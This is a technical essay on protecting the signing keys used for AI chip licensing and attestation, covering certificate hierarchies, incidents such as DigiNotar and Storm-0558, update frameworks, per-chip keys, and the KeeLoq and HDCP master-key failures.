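Revocation also harms lawful owners. Revoking factory A's certificate invalidates the thief's forgeries and the certificate of every genuine chip from factory A. If four factory keys each covered a million chips, revoking one key's certificate would make a million chips fail attestation until the maker certified their device keys again. The maker can reduce this number by retiring each factory key after it has certified a set number of chips. It can then destroy the retired private key, which has no more devices to certify.

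### Limits written into a certificate

A maker can write limits on an intermediate key into the key's certificate. In the IETF standard, a flag marks the holder as an authority that may sign other certificates, and a path length sets how many further intermediates may come below it. In the switch tray's chain, the product key would need a path length of one, to allow for the factory key, and the factory key would need zero.

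Other fields restrict which names an authority may certify and what a key may be used for. The standard has no field for a product line, but a designer can include the product in every device's name and restrict the factory key to names that include it. A thief who stole the factory key for switch trays then couldn't use it to certify a fake GPU.

The authority flag is especially important for device keys. Millions of them are in hardware that their owners control, and somebody will probably extract one eventually. If verifiers ignored the flag, that person could use the key to certify any number of invented chips, much as a thief could with a factory key.

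NVIDIA's GPUs need extra care because the device identity key signs the certificate for the chip's attestation key. A thief who extracted the device identity key could certify attestation keys under many different names. The verifier can guard against this by identifying the chip from its device identity certificate, which the thief can't alter, rather than from the name in the attestation key's certificate.

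These limits work only if the verifier enforces them, and the IETF standard makes support for some of them optional. If a maker marks a field as critical, a verifier that can't process it must reject the certificate. A verifier may ignore an unmarked field that it doesn't recognise.

Even a verifier that follows the standard can accept certificates that the designer meant to block. A limit on names applies only to the types of name it covers, so a certificate with no name of those types passes. A thief could therefore identify the device with another type of name, unless the verifier requires the expected one. Limits on a certificate's purpose usually appear only in the last certificate of a chain, so a designer who wants one to restrict an intermediate must program the verifier to apply it there.

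A verifier can also enforce its own limits, such as a list of permitted names that it applies before reading any certificate. Richardson suggests asking whether a device fixes the number of levels it will accept or lets the operator of the hierarchy add more. A fixed number means less code and fewer surprises, but the operator can't add a level without updating the device.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that vouched for websites, government services and electronic signatures. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the official investigation by the security company Fox-IT, shows how an intruder got past most of the protections described so far. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

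The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. One was valid for any address ending in google.com, and attackers used it to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators found that requests to check that certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

The intruder could use a DigiNotar private key without copying it. DigiNotar kept its keys in an HSM, and staff activated them with smartcards. But the servers signed revocation lists automatically, which required the keys to be active. These included the keys of DigiNotar's root authorities, so an intruder in the server could potentially have used those too.

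All eight certificate servers were on the same part of the network, and the intruder took control of every one. DigiNotar's many authorities had different keys, but the shared network exposed nearly all of them. The exception was an authority for retail payments. DigiNotar told the investigators that this authority's smartcard had stayed in a vault throughout, and the investigators did not require the removal of its certificates. The only evidence is the company's word, but it shows the advantage of keeping a key offline when nobody needs it.

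The damage was worldwide because browsers placed no useful limit on what DigiNotar could certify. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that browsers trusted about 600 authorities and accepted a certificate for any website from any of them. So DigiNotar, a Dutch company, could vouch for Google to a user in Iran. If browsers had limited DigiNotar to addresses ending in .nl, they would have rejected the false Google certificate.

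Google's Chrome browser eventually exposed the false certificate because it made an additional check on certificates for Google's own sites. A user in Iran reported the resulting warning on 28 August. DigiNotar had found other false certificates on 19 July and revoked them, but it had missed this one.

Software also ignored a certificate's limits in this case. Someone using the name ComodoHacker signed a Windows program with the false Google certificate, and Windows accepted the signature even though the certificate did not list software signing among its purposes. None of the 333 false certificates that the investigators recovered had the authority flag, so it should not have been possible to use them to issue others. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues cautioned that some software may ignore that flag as well.

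Revoking the false certificates one by one was not enough, because nobody could list them all. For 198 of the 531, investigators found a log entry but no certificate, so they had no serial number to revoke. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which were on the compromised servers. DigiNotar's software may also have been able to produce a false certificate that had the same serial number and dates as a genuine one and differed only in its public key, so even certificates that appeared to predate the break-in were suspect. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

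A chipmaker is more likely to avoid this outcome because it knows which chips it has made. On 1 September DigiNotar changed its revocation service to approve only certificates in its own records, which blocked the unknown ones. A chipmaker could do the same if a factory key were stolen, and genuine chips would keep their certificates. Its list of genuine chips would need to include each chip's public key, since a forger can copy a serial number. The list should also be stored where an intruder in the factory can't change it.

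The more people depend on an authority, the harder it is to remove. Comodo, an authority with about a quarter of the world market, suffered a similar attack in March 2011, and ENISA noted that authorities of that size are arguably "too large to fail". A chipmaker's root could be just as hard to remove, because verifiers that stopped trusting it would reject every lawful chip along with the false ones.

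### When someone steals the root

Someone who steals the root key can create new intermediate keys with whatever limits they choose, so the levels below provide no protection. The thief can also sign revocation lists that make verifiers reject genuine intermediates, which might halt lawful chips that need licences.

Recovery from a stolen root key depends on where the root's public key is stored. For attestation, it is stored in the verifier, whose operators can replace it with an ordinary software update. If the thief has only the root key, a new root can certify the existing product keys. The certificates inside the chips then remain valid, because the product and factory keys that signed the levels below have not changed. NVIDIA publishes fingerprints of its intermediate certificates, which would help verifiers distinguish the old ones from any the thief created.

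A firmware root is much harder to replace because its public key, or a hash of it, is in the chip. Richardson notes that changing a key stored in fuses usually means replacing the whole device. At an illustrative $30,000 each, replacing 4 million accelerators would cost $120 billion. The maker would more likely leave most of the chips in use and accept that someone with the stolen private key could sign firmware for them.

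### One root or several

Designers can prepare for this by giving each chip more than one root key. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, stores four elliptic-curve keys and four post-quantum keys in 464 bytes of permanent memory, according to its *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. The maker can revoke any of them and use the rest. But a chip has only the keys that the factory installed, according to Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*.

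Spare roots make recovery easier but give thieves more targets. Suppose each root has an independent 0.1% chance of theft in a year. If every chip accepts firmware signed with any one of four roots, the chance that a thief gets a key that works on every chip rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Storing the spares in separate vaults and never using them should lower that risk. A thief with one working root might also sign firmware that revokes the other three and locks the maker out. To prevent this, the chips could require a signature from a second root before revoking any key.

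The maker can instead give each generation of chips its own root, so that a stolen root key exposes only one generation. This is easy to enforce for firmware, because each chip contains only the root for its own generation. An attestation verifier, however, has to store every root and know which one applies to each chip. If it accepts any root for any chip, it has the same weakness as the browsers that trusted DigiNotar.

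Roots can also belong to different organisations. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, has a specification for devices that hold identity certificates from several owners, each with its own root. A regulator could then certify chips under a root that NVIDIA does not control, and someone who stole NVIDIA's root key could not use it to deceive the regulator's verifier. But the regulator would first have to check that the chips were genuine. If it relied on NVIDIA's certificates for that, someone who already had NVIDIA's root key could enrol fake chips. It would be safer to enrol chips at the factory or during an inspection.

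Existing hardware only partly supports this. BlueField-3 has extra slots for customers' certificate chains, but NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anyone but NVIDIA for the separate security chips it covers.

Requiring signatures from two independent roots gives the strongest protection against theft. If each has the same 0.1% risk, the chance of thieves taking both in one year is one in a million. But losing either key would stop all new signatures, and this is about twice as likely as losing a single key. The trade is reasonable for firmware, because the maker signs it only occasionally and chips can keep running it while the owners recover a lost key from backup. For licences that expire every eight days, a long interruption at either root could halt lawful chips unless both roots had already certified spare intermediates.

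## Separate keys for separate powers

A hierarchy of root and intermediate keys helps an owner recover from a theft, but it doesn't limit what a stolen key can do. If a chip accepts one key for both firmware and licences, an intruder who breaks into the licence server can also install firmware. To prevent this, designers can give each power its own key and make the chip reject that key for any other use.

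### Five powers and how often each is used

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) defines a key's risk as the chance that it is stolen multiplied by the harm the theft would do. The chance depends heavily on how people use and store the key. If one key has several uses, it has to be as exposed as its most frequent use requires, and anyone who steals it can do the harm that its most powerful use allows.

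The five main powers over an AI chip differ widely in how often someone has to sign:

| Power | How often the key signs | Where its owner can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A few times a year | Offline, with several people approving each release |
| Licences | About six times a second, for 4 million chips on eight-day licences | Online |
| Device identity | Once for each chip made | At the factory |
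| Reference measurements | Once for each firmware release | Offline, with different staff from those who sign firmware |
| Emergency orders | Rarely or never | Offline, but within a few hours' reach |

The powers also belong with different organisations. Petrie argues that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. Refusing a customer, for example, could bring them bad publicity.

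An emergency order is a signed message that tells chips to stop, or to reject a stolen key. Such orders work poorly against smugglers because, as Petrie points out, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places with no internet connection. Those chips stop only when their licences run out. A key that can only stop chips is therefore useful to a saboteur but nearly worthless to a smuggler.

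A regulator may also want an order that lets chips run without licences while its servers are down. That order would work as a licence for every chip at once, so the key that signs it would be very valuable to a smuggler. The regulator should use a different key to sign orders that stop chips.

### Checking the purpose as well as the signature

The chip must check both that a message's signature is valid and that the signing key has authority over that kind of message. The simplest way to enforce this authority is to store each public key in a separate location and have each checker read only the location it needs. The firmware checker, for example, then never loads the licence key.

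Each message should also begin with a label that identifies its type. Suppose a regulator uses one key to sign both licences and receipts that confirm an inventory, and both types of message consist of a device ID followed by two numbers. An owner could then load a receipt as a licence. A label prevents this if the signature covers it. Otherwise the owner could change the label without invalidating the signature.

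The keys a chip accepts can also depend on its stage of life. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes an older version of that security chip with room for eight firmware keys, each designated for testing, development or production. Before using a key, the chip reads its current stage from the controller that records it. A chip that has left the factory can therefore reject firmware signed with a test key, even though the test key is still in its permanent memory.

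### Storm-0558, 2023

Microsoft had separate keys for separate purposes, but an espionage group got around the separation because one check was missing. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several investigators have linked it to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report, gives the fullest account.

The keys in this case signed tokens, short messages that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. One system signed tokens for consumer accounts, and another signed tokens for business and government accounts. Storm-0558 obtained a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. The group used it to forge tokens for government accounts, and Microsoft's mail service, Exchange Online, accepted them.

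The flaw arose when Microsoft, at customers' request, provided a single address from which software could fetch the current public keys of both its consumer and enterprise systems. Microsoft did not adequately update the code libraries that checked tokens, so they did not distinguish between the two kinds of key. The mail service confirmed that a token's signature matched a key on the list, but did not check which system the key belonged to.

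This flaw let anyone holding one consumer key access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Storm-0558 entered accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the chip export controls.

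The State Department noticed unusual activity on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens with one of its keys. It later examined 46 hypotheses about the theft, but still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024.

Once Microsoft invalidated the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back in by phishing, which suggests that the forged tokens had stopped working. Microsoft could invalidate the key quickly because it ran the servers that checked the tokens, but a chipmaker has no such control over a smuggled chip.

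An AI chip could easily have the same flaw. A programmer might put all the trusted public keys in one list and write one function that accepts a signature from any of them. Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake, because every genuine message would pass. To find it, testers would have to try each key on each kind of message. With five keys and five kinds of message, the chip should reject 20 of the 25 combinations.

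### When one key can replace another

Petrie's 2024 design would pass this test, because the chip checks firmware and licences with different public keys. But the regulator's public key, which checks licences, is inside the firmware, so a thief with the firmware-signing key can replace it. The test misses this attack because the thief doesn't need to pass off one kind of message as another.

A small graph shows these dependencies. An arrow from A to B means that whoever holds key A can change the code that verifies B's signatures or replace B's public key.

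```
Firmware-signing key ────┬──> Licence-signing key
                         └──> Emergency-order key

Verifier-software key ───┬──> Device-identity authority's key
                         └──> Reference-measurement key
```

The upper half shows the checks inside the chip, and the lower half shows the checks made by the outside verifier, which is ordinary software on a server. Whoever signs that software can change which identity certificates and reference measurements it accepts.

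A thief gains the powers of the stolen key and of every key the arrows lead to from it, however many steps away. Real chips can have several steps. In Caliptra, the open-source security block, one set of keys signs the block's own firmware and another signs a list of approved firmware for the rest of the chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, Caliptra's firmware keys endorse the list keys. If an accelerator's licence check were in firmware on that list, the arrows would run from Caliptra's firmware keys to the list keys, and then to the licence-signing key.

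If the firmware-signing key can still be used to bypass the licence check, separating it from the licence-signing key protects only the firmware. Suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief can defeat the licence check is then about 2%, because either key is enough. The separation is still valuable because the licence-signing key is online and more likely to be stolen, and a thief who takes it cannot use it to install software.

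An arrow therefore does least harm when it runs from a well-guarded key to an exposed one. A designer can create an arrow in the other direction by accident. For example, if licences can carry settings for the chip, including one that turns off signature checks for engineers, an intruder in the licence server could install any firmware.

Emergency orders can also give one key power over another. If the emergency key can sign an order replacing a stolen licence-signing key, anyone who steals the emergency key can install their own licence-signing key. If it can only order chips to reject the old key, the thief can halt chips but cannot license them. This restriction is safer, but an emergency order then leaves chips without a working licence key unless they already hold a spare.

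Designers may also overlook the key that unlocks debugging, which lets engineers inspect and change a chip's internal state. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for its boot program describes a separate procedure for this. The chip answers an unlock request with its identifier and a random number, which ties the authorization to that chip. Caliptra also erases its own secrets when debugging opens. But if the licence check runs elsewhere on the chip, someone with debug access may be able to skip it, so the graph needs an arrow from the debug key to the licence-signing key.

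### Hardwiring the licence key

Moving the regulator's public key from firmware to permanent memory would not be enough to stop someone who stole the firmware-signing key from bypassing the regulator's signature check. The thief could leave the public key alone and sign firmware that skips the check or ignores its result.

Petrie's 2025 design does the whole licence check in fixed circuits, so the check doesn't depend on firmware. Each of the chip's security blocks contains its own random-number generator, public key, signature checker and usage counter. Ordinary firmware on a microcontroller may carry nonces out of the block and licences into it, but the block treats everything outside itself as untrusted.

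A thief with the firmware-signing key therefore can't forge a licence to put these blocks to forbidden use. The thief could still commit sabotage by writing firmware that fails to deliver genuine licences, which would halt the chip.

The circuits take up little space. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for each block, most of them for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100. The larger cost is in flexibility:

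- **Theft.** No update can make the chip stop accepting a stolen key. If the key is in the firmware, lawful owners can at least install a replacement.
- **Change of regulator.** If a government gives the job to another agency, the old agency has to hand over the private key, and nobody can be certain that it kept no copy.
- **Change of rules.** Firmware can later enforce more detailed limits than a simple allowance. A fixed circuit will enforce the same rule for as long as the chip lasts.
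- **New batches.** Giving a new batch its own key in mask ROM means making at least one new photomask, the template that prints a layer of the circuit.

A factory could avoid the last of these drawbacks by writing the public key into antifuses, which it can set only once, after making the chip. Petrie prefers hardwiring because it reduces the risk that someone writes the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. With a hardwired key, an attacker would have to tamper with the chip's design or manufacture, so Petrie also recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

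Hardwiring several keys, each with a fuse that disables it, would restore some flexibility. The older OpenTitan design has a byte of one-time memory for each of its eight keys, which the factory can use to invalidate that key permanently. Deciding who may burn a fuse is difficult once the chip is in use. If firmware can do it, anyone who steals the firmware-signing key can disable every licence key and permanently halt the chip.

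The regulator's key also can't be hardwired into chips that already exist. On those chips, the key has to be in the firmware, and the best protection is to make the firmware harder to forge.

### Firmware that needs two signatures

Caliptra can require two organisations to approve its firmware: the vendor, which makes the chip, and the owner, which is usually the cloud company that runs it. In revision 2.1 of the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the boot program checks the vendor's keys against a hash in the chip's fuses, and does the same for the owner's keys if the fuses contain an owner hash. It then verifies each organisation's signature on a header that fixes the hashes of all the code.

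Each organisation signs with an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key, so one firmware file carries four signatures. If any signature fails its check, the firmware does not start.

A chip with no owner hash in its fuses is much less protected, because its boot program accepts any owner public key included in the firmware file. A thief with the vendor's private keys could create a new owner key pair, sign the firmware with the vendor's keys and the new owner key, and include the new public key in the file, so that both signatures would be valid. The boot program records the owner key's hash in a certificate, so an outside verifier can notice the substitution, but the firmware will already be running.

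Caliptra also does not change the owner key when it updates firmware without a restart. This stops an intruder from substituting a key on a running chip, but anyone with physical control of the machine can restart it.

Even with the fuse set, the owner's signature protects only against sabotage. It stops someone with the vendor's keys from installing harmful firmware on a cloud company's chips without that company's approval. A smuggler who owns the chips holds the owner's keys and will sign firmware that has no licence check.

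To prevent forbidden use, the second key would have to belong to the regulator, and the factory would have to burn that key's hash into the fuses before selling the chip, so that the buyer couldn't burn in a different one. A thief would then need private keys from both the chipmaker and the regulator to remove the licence check.

The regulator would also have to sign every firmware release, including urgent security fixes. If it signed whatever the chipmaker sent, it would still block a thief who had only the chipmaker's keys, but it would not catch a backdoor that an intruder had added in the chipmaker's build system. To catch one, the regulator would need engineers who could review the code, or rebuild the firmware from source and compare the result with the chipmaker's version.

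### Reference measurements as a check on firmware

Firmware signed with stolen keys may run but still fail attestation. In Caliptra, the boot program hashes the firmware before starting it and uses that hash to derive a new private key. It then signs a certificate that contains the hash and the matching public key. The firmware receives the new private key but never the chip's permanent identity key. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key from the genuine version and a certificate containing its own hash.

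This works because the boot program is in ROM, so a signed update can't replace it. The firmware hash in the certificate won't match the signed reference measurements, so the thief also needs the key that signs those measurements to deceive the verifier. If the chipmaker used one key to sign both firmware and measurements, stealing that key would be enough to deceive the verifier.

NVIDIA signs its reference measurements under a separate key hierarchy from the one for device identity. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the three levels of the measurement hierarchy. A root key certifies an intermediate key for a product, which certifies the key that signs files in CoRIM, a standard format for reference measurements. Because the two hierarchies are separate, someone who stole a factory's identity key could not approve altered firmware, and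 someone who stole the CoRIM signing key could not create valid identities for fake chips.

The verifier must also keep the two hierarchies separate. Each CoRIM file contains a web link to the certificate of the key that signed it, and a forger could insert a link to their own certificate. The verifier must check that the certificate chain ends at the CoRIM root, and not accept NVIDIA's device-identity root instead. A verifier that used the same list of NVIDIA roots for both hierarchies would repeat Microsoft's mistake.

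Reference measurements help only when a chip has to report to a verifier. A smuggler who never submits the chip to attestation can run altered firmware without anyone checking its hash.

### The Update Framework

Software distributors have faced stolen signing keys for much longer than chip regulators have. In August 2008 an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat used the company's key to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Around the same time, someone broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had.

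Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework to limit the damage from such thefts. It divides authority over updates among four roles. The 2010 paper called one of these roles "release", but The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* now calls it "snapshot".

- **Root** lists the valid keys for every role, including its own.
- **Targets** lists the files that computers may install, with their hashes.
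- **Snapshot** lists the current version of each of the other lists except the timestamp, so that a computer does not combine files from different dates.
- **Timestamp** identifies the latest snapshot. Its signature expires soon, so an attacker can't present an old snapshot as current for long.

A computer checking for updates first reads the timestamp, which contains the hash of the snapshot. The snapshot contains the hash of the targets list, and the targets list contains the hash of the update. To insert a malicious file, an attacker must forge all three, or take over the root role and appoint new keys for the others.

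The table gives the results of the analysis by Samuel and colleagues. It assumes that the attacker can also answer the computer's requests for updates and, if a role requires several signatures, has stolen enough of its keys to provide them.

| Stolen keys | Install malicious software | Hide new updates | Mix files from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
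| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The time limits come from the expiry dates on lists that the attacker cannot forge. An attacker with only the timestamp key can keep presenting an old snapshot until one of the other lists expires.

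Losing the targets key is often more dangerous than it looks in the table. Many projects keep the timestamp and snapshot keys on a server that signs automatically, so an intruder who breaks into that server gets both. The targets key is then the only remaining barrier to malicious software. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that the targets and root roles each require at least two signatures, while one key is enough for each of the others. The current specification of The Update Framework also prohibits online keys for the role that computers ultimately trust for the files they install.

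In graph terms, the root key has an arrow to every other key. The Update Framework keeps these arrows and relies on the root key being offline and rarely used, and on people storing the keys separately. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store several together, making them no safer than a single key.

For AI chips, this arrangement would mainly prevent sabotage. A data centre could use it to block harmful firmware sent by an intruder in the chipmaker's update servers. It wouldn't stop a smuggler, who would bypass the update software and load forged firmware straight onto the chip, where only the chip's own checks apply. Moving all four roles into the chip would require a more complicated boot program and some proof of the current time.

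### Uptane

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to vehicles, which contain many small computers called electronic control units. It divides authority between two repositories. The Image repository lists all the software the manufacturer has approved, and its most important keys are kept offline. The Director repository uses online keys to tell each vehicle which of that software to install. If a unit checks both repositories, an intruder who controls the Director can choose among approved files but cannot add a malicious one.

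Some units have too little memory or processing power for both checks, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's instructions. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* warns that someone who has the Director's targets key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on these units. It recommends both checks wherever possible and requires them for the primary unit, which receives updates for the others.

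Accelerator boards also contain small controllers that run their own firmware, such as those that manage power. If a designer saves memory by making one of these controllers check only an online key, an intruder who steals that key can install software on the controller. The main processor's stricter checks will help only if the processor does not rely on information from that controller.

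## A different key for every chip

Separate keys for separate powers limit what a thief can do to each chip, but not how many chips the thief can attack. The smallest possible compartment is a single chip with a secret that no other chip has, so that someone who extracts the secret can't use it on another chip. The main danger is then a breach at the chipmaker or authorizer, which may have to store a matching secret for every chip.

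### Naming a chip is not the same as giving it a key

The device ID in Petrie's 2024 licences stops an owner from copying a genuine licence to other chips, but a thief with the licence-signing key can sign a licence for any ID. The thief can forge licences for a million chips by running the same program a million times with a different ID each time.

The number of chips affected by a key theft depends on the key each chip uses to check its licence, and in that design every chip uses the same one. To limit the damage to one chip, the secret needed to forge a licence must differ from chip to chip. An authorizer could create a million signing keys and have the factory put a different public key in each chip.

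A licensing scheme could also use symmetric cryptography, in which the authorizer and the chip share a secret, with a different secret for each chip. The authorizer combines the secret with the licence to produce a short code, and the chip repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone who extracted a chip's secret could forge licences only for that chip.

### Three ways to create the secrets

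The cheapest method is to compute every chip's key from one master key. A key derivation function (KDF) mixes a secret with other data to produce a new key, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. For chip number i, the factory calculates

K<sub>i</sub> = KDF(K<sub>master</sub>, ID<sub>i</sub>)

and writes the result into the chip. The authorizer stores only the master key, which might be 32 bytes long, and recalculates a chip's key whenever it needs it. A thief who extracts one chip's key cannot work out the master key or any other chip's key. A thief with the master key can calculate the key of every chip from its ID, which is not secret. That includes chips the factory has not made yet.

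The authorizer can instead generate a random key for each chip and keep all the keys in a database. A thief who copies half the database gets half the keys, and a copy made in March does not contain the keys of chips made in April. The authorizer can also delete the keys of scrapped chips. But the database may be too large for an HSM, which can easily hold one master key. The authorizer can encrypt the database with a key that stays in an HSM, so a thief needs both the files and the use of that HSM.

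In the third method, each chip generates its own key pair and sends only the public key to the maker, which records it and usually certifies it. The maker therefore has no central store of the chips' secret keys, and a thief who copies its records can't use them to impersonate a chip. The maker must still protect the records from alteration, because an intruder who replaces a chip's public key with their own can impersonate that chip.

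| Method | Theft of one chip's secret | Copying the central store | Altering the central store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys derived from a master key | Exposes one chip | Exposes every chip, past and future | Stops genuine chips from working with the authorizer |
| Random keys in a database | Exposes one chip | Exposes every chip in the copy | Stops the affected chips from working with the authorizer |
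| Key pairs generated on the chip | Exposes one chip | Exposes no chip | Lets impostors pass as registered chips |

On-chip key pairs are the best choice for attestation, but a design that uses them still needs a signing key or shared secrets for licences. A chip's key pair can show which chip sent a message, but not that a licence came from the regulator, because the private key is in the chip and anyone may know the public key.

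### Who else has seen the private key

A key that the chip generates itself has never existed anywhere else, provided that the chip's random numbers are good. Richardson warns that a device may lack a verifiable random-number generator, and cites a successful attack on devices with weak ones. One flaw of this kind can compromise many chips at once. If every chip of one model draws its keys from too small a range, an attacker can generate the likely keys and check them against a copy of the maker's database of public keys, which would otherwise be harmless to copy.

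Some manufacturers avoid this problem by generating the private keys on factory computers. The randomness is easier to check there, and the factory can prepare certificates in advance, so the production line does not have to wait for the certificate authority. But an intruder in the factory may see every private key. Richardson notes that installing each key immediately and never storing it greatly reduces the time in which an intruder could see it. This also brings back some of the waiting.

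In another method, the silicon supplier puts a secret seed in each chip. The chip and the manufacturer separately calculate the same key pair from the seed, and the manufacturer certifies the public key. The supplier has to send the seeds to the manufacturer, often in batches by courier. The manufacturer can destroy them as soon as it has issued the certificates, but anyone who intercepts a batch before then can impersonate every chip whose seed is in it.

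Outsiders can rarely confirm that a company destroyed its copies of the keys. The 2026 forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, though the engineer calls this speculative. If they do, a government could obtain the secrets by legal order.

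### Identity keys that depend on firmware

Caliptra uses a secret unique to each chip to derive a different private key for each version of its firmware. It follows an approach called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), as does NVIDIA's BlueField-3.

According to NVIDIA, BlueField-3 generates two certificates at start-up, one containing a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the other containing a hash of the main firmware. The chip signs its reports with the private key for the final certificate.

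This can limit how long a stolen key remains useful. Suppose a bug in the main firmware lets an intruder read the final private key. Once the maker fixes the bug, the updated chip calculates a new key, and a verifier can refuse reports whose certificate contains the old firmware's hash. An update does not help if someone extracts the unique device secret, because the thief can calculate the new keys too.

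A draft specification from the Open Compute Project warns against treating a firmware change as revocation. If the chip returns to its old firmware, it recalculates the old key, and the old certificate becomes usable again. An owner who wants to reject a key permanently needs a separate revocation list.

The same draft describes a defence against someone who copied the device secrets before delivery. Caliptra can calculate one of its identity keys from the unique device secret and a second value, called field entropy, which the data-centre operator can write into fuses when the chip arrives. The operator then certifies that key under its own root. A thief who copied only the device secret at the factory can't calculate the key.

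For export controls, however, the operator may be the smuggler. An operator who chose the field entropy knows it, and could combine it with a device secret bought from a thief at the factory. A regulator that wanted this protection would need someone other than the chip's owner to write the field entropy, or the chip to generate it internally.

### A million chips with a thousand keys each

In the symmetric version of Petrie's security block, each block has its own 256-bit key for checking licences, stored in antifuses. To make a licence, the authorizer encrypts the block's nonce with that key. The block does the same calculation and accepts the licence if the results match.

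Petrie advises making the secrets unique, so that an attacker who scans one block does not unlock many. If every block in every chip had the same key, a single successful scan would defeat the whole system. If each chip had one key for all its blocks, every successful scan would unlock one chip. With a different key in each block, an attacker would need to extract most of a chip's keys to use the chip. That is more than 500 keys for a chip with 1,000 blocks, and more than 5 million for 10,000 such chips.

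Petrie's calculations elsewhere in the paper assume 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, which makes a billion different keys. At 32 bytes each, the keys take up 32 gigabytes. They would fit on a cheap memory stick, and an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over four minutes. The amount of data therefore offers almost no protection.

The authorizer also can't keep these keys offline, because the computers that issue licences need constant access to all of them. Petrie assumes two licences a day for each block, or about 23,000 a second for the million chips. A block accepts only codes made with its own key, so an intermediate key can't do the daily signing.

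Deriving the keys in two steps makes this less dangerous. The authorizer derives a key for each licence server from the master key, then derives the block keys from the server's key. Each server needs only its own key, and the master key can stay offline. An intruder in one server can forge licences for that server's chips but cannot calculate the keys for the rest.

If someone copies the database or the master key, recovery may be impossible because the antifuses can't be rewritten. The stolen keys remain valid for as long as the chips last, unless the factory also installed spare keys from a separate store.

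A chip that uses symmetric keys also holds a secret that attackers could extract, whereas Petrie's main design stores only a public key. Symmetric blocks are therefore best used alongside blocks that check signatures, in case the signature algorithm is broken.

### KeeLoq: a master key inside the product

KeeLoq is a system for wireless car keys and garage-door openers. Each remote control has its own secret key, but the receivers contain a manufacturer key from which the remotes' keys can be worked out. In 2008 researchers showed they could extract the manufacturer key from commercial receivers. Anyone with this key could copy a remote control from a distance after overhearing at most two of its messages.

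The individual keys gave little protection because the master key was in products that customers could buy and take apart. The manufacturer put it there so that a receiver could learn to recognise any new remote without contacting a central database.

Designers of AI chip governance could face the same temptation with landmarks, the servers that check a chip's location by timing its replies. If chips proved their identity with symmetric keys, each landmark would need either the master key or the secrets of every chip it might check. There could be hundreds of landmarks in rented buildings around the world, and a thief would only have to break into one. If chips sign their replies instead, the landmarks need only public keys.

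### HDCP: a master key hidden in the device keys

A master key can also leak even if no product stores it. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video sent from a device such as a disc player to a screen. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the private keys of about 40 devices were enough to reconstruct the central authority's master secret.

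Each HDCP device has a public key of 40 binary digits, half ones and half zeros, and a private key of 40 large numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys. Each device then adds up its own private numbers in the positions where the other's public key has a one. The authority chooses the private keys so that both devices get the same total, which becomes their shared secret.

To make this work for every pair of devices, the authority uses a secret table S with 40 rows and 40 columns. If v is a device's public key and u is its private key, then

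u = S × v

where all the sums wrap around at 2<sup>56</sup>, as a clock wraps around at 12. The table contains 1,600 unknown numbers. Each private key that someone extracts from a device supplies 40 linear equations about them, which contain only multiplication by known numbers and addition. Forty devices supply 1,600 equations, and an ordinary computer can solve these in seconds.

The 40 public keys must differ enough that none of the equations repeats information from the others. Crosby and colleagues tested random sets of keys and found that 40 keys were enough about 30% of the time, while 50 keys contained a suitable set of 40 99.9% of the time. Devices give their public keys to anyone who asks, so an attacker could check that a set was suitable before extracting any private keys.

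An attacker did not even have to open 40 devices. Under the HDCP licence agreement, a manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, far more than enough to calculate the master secret.

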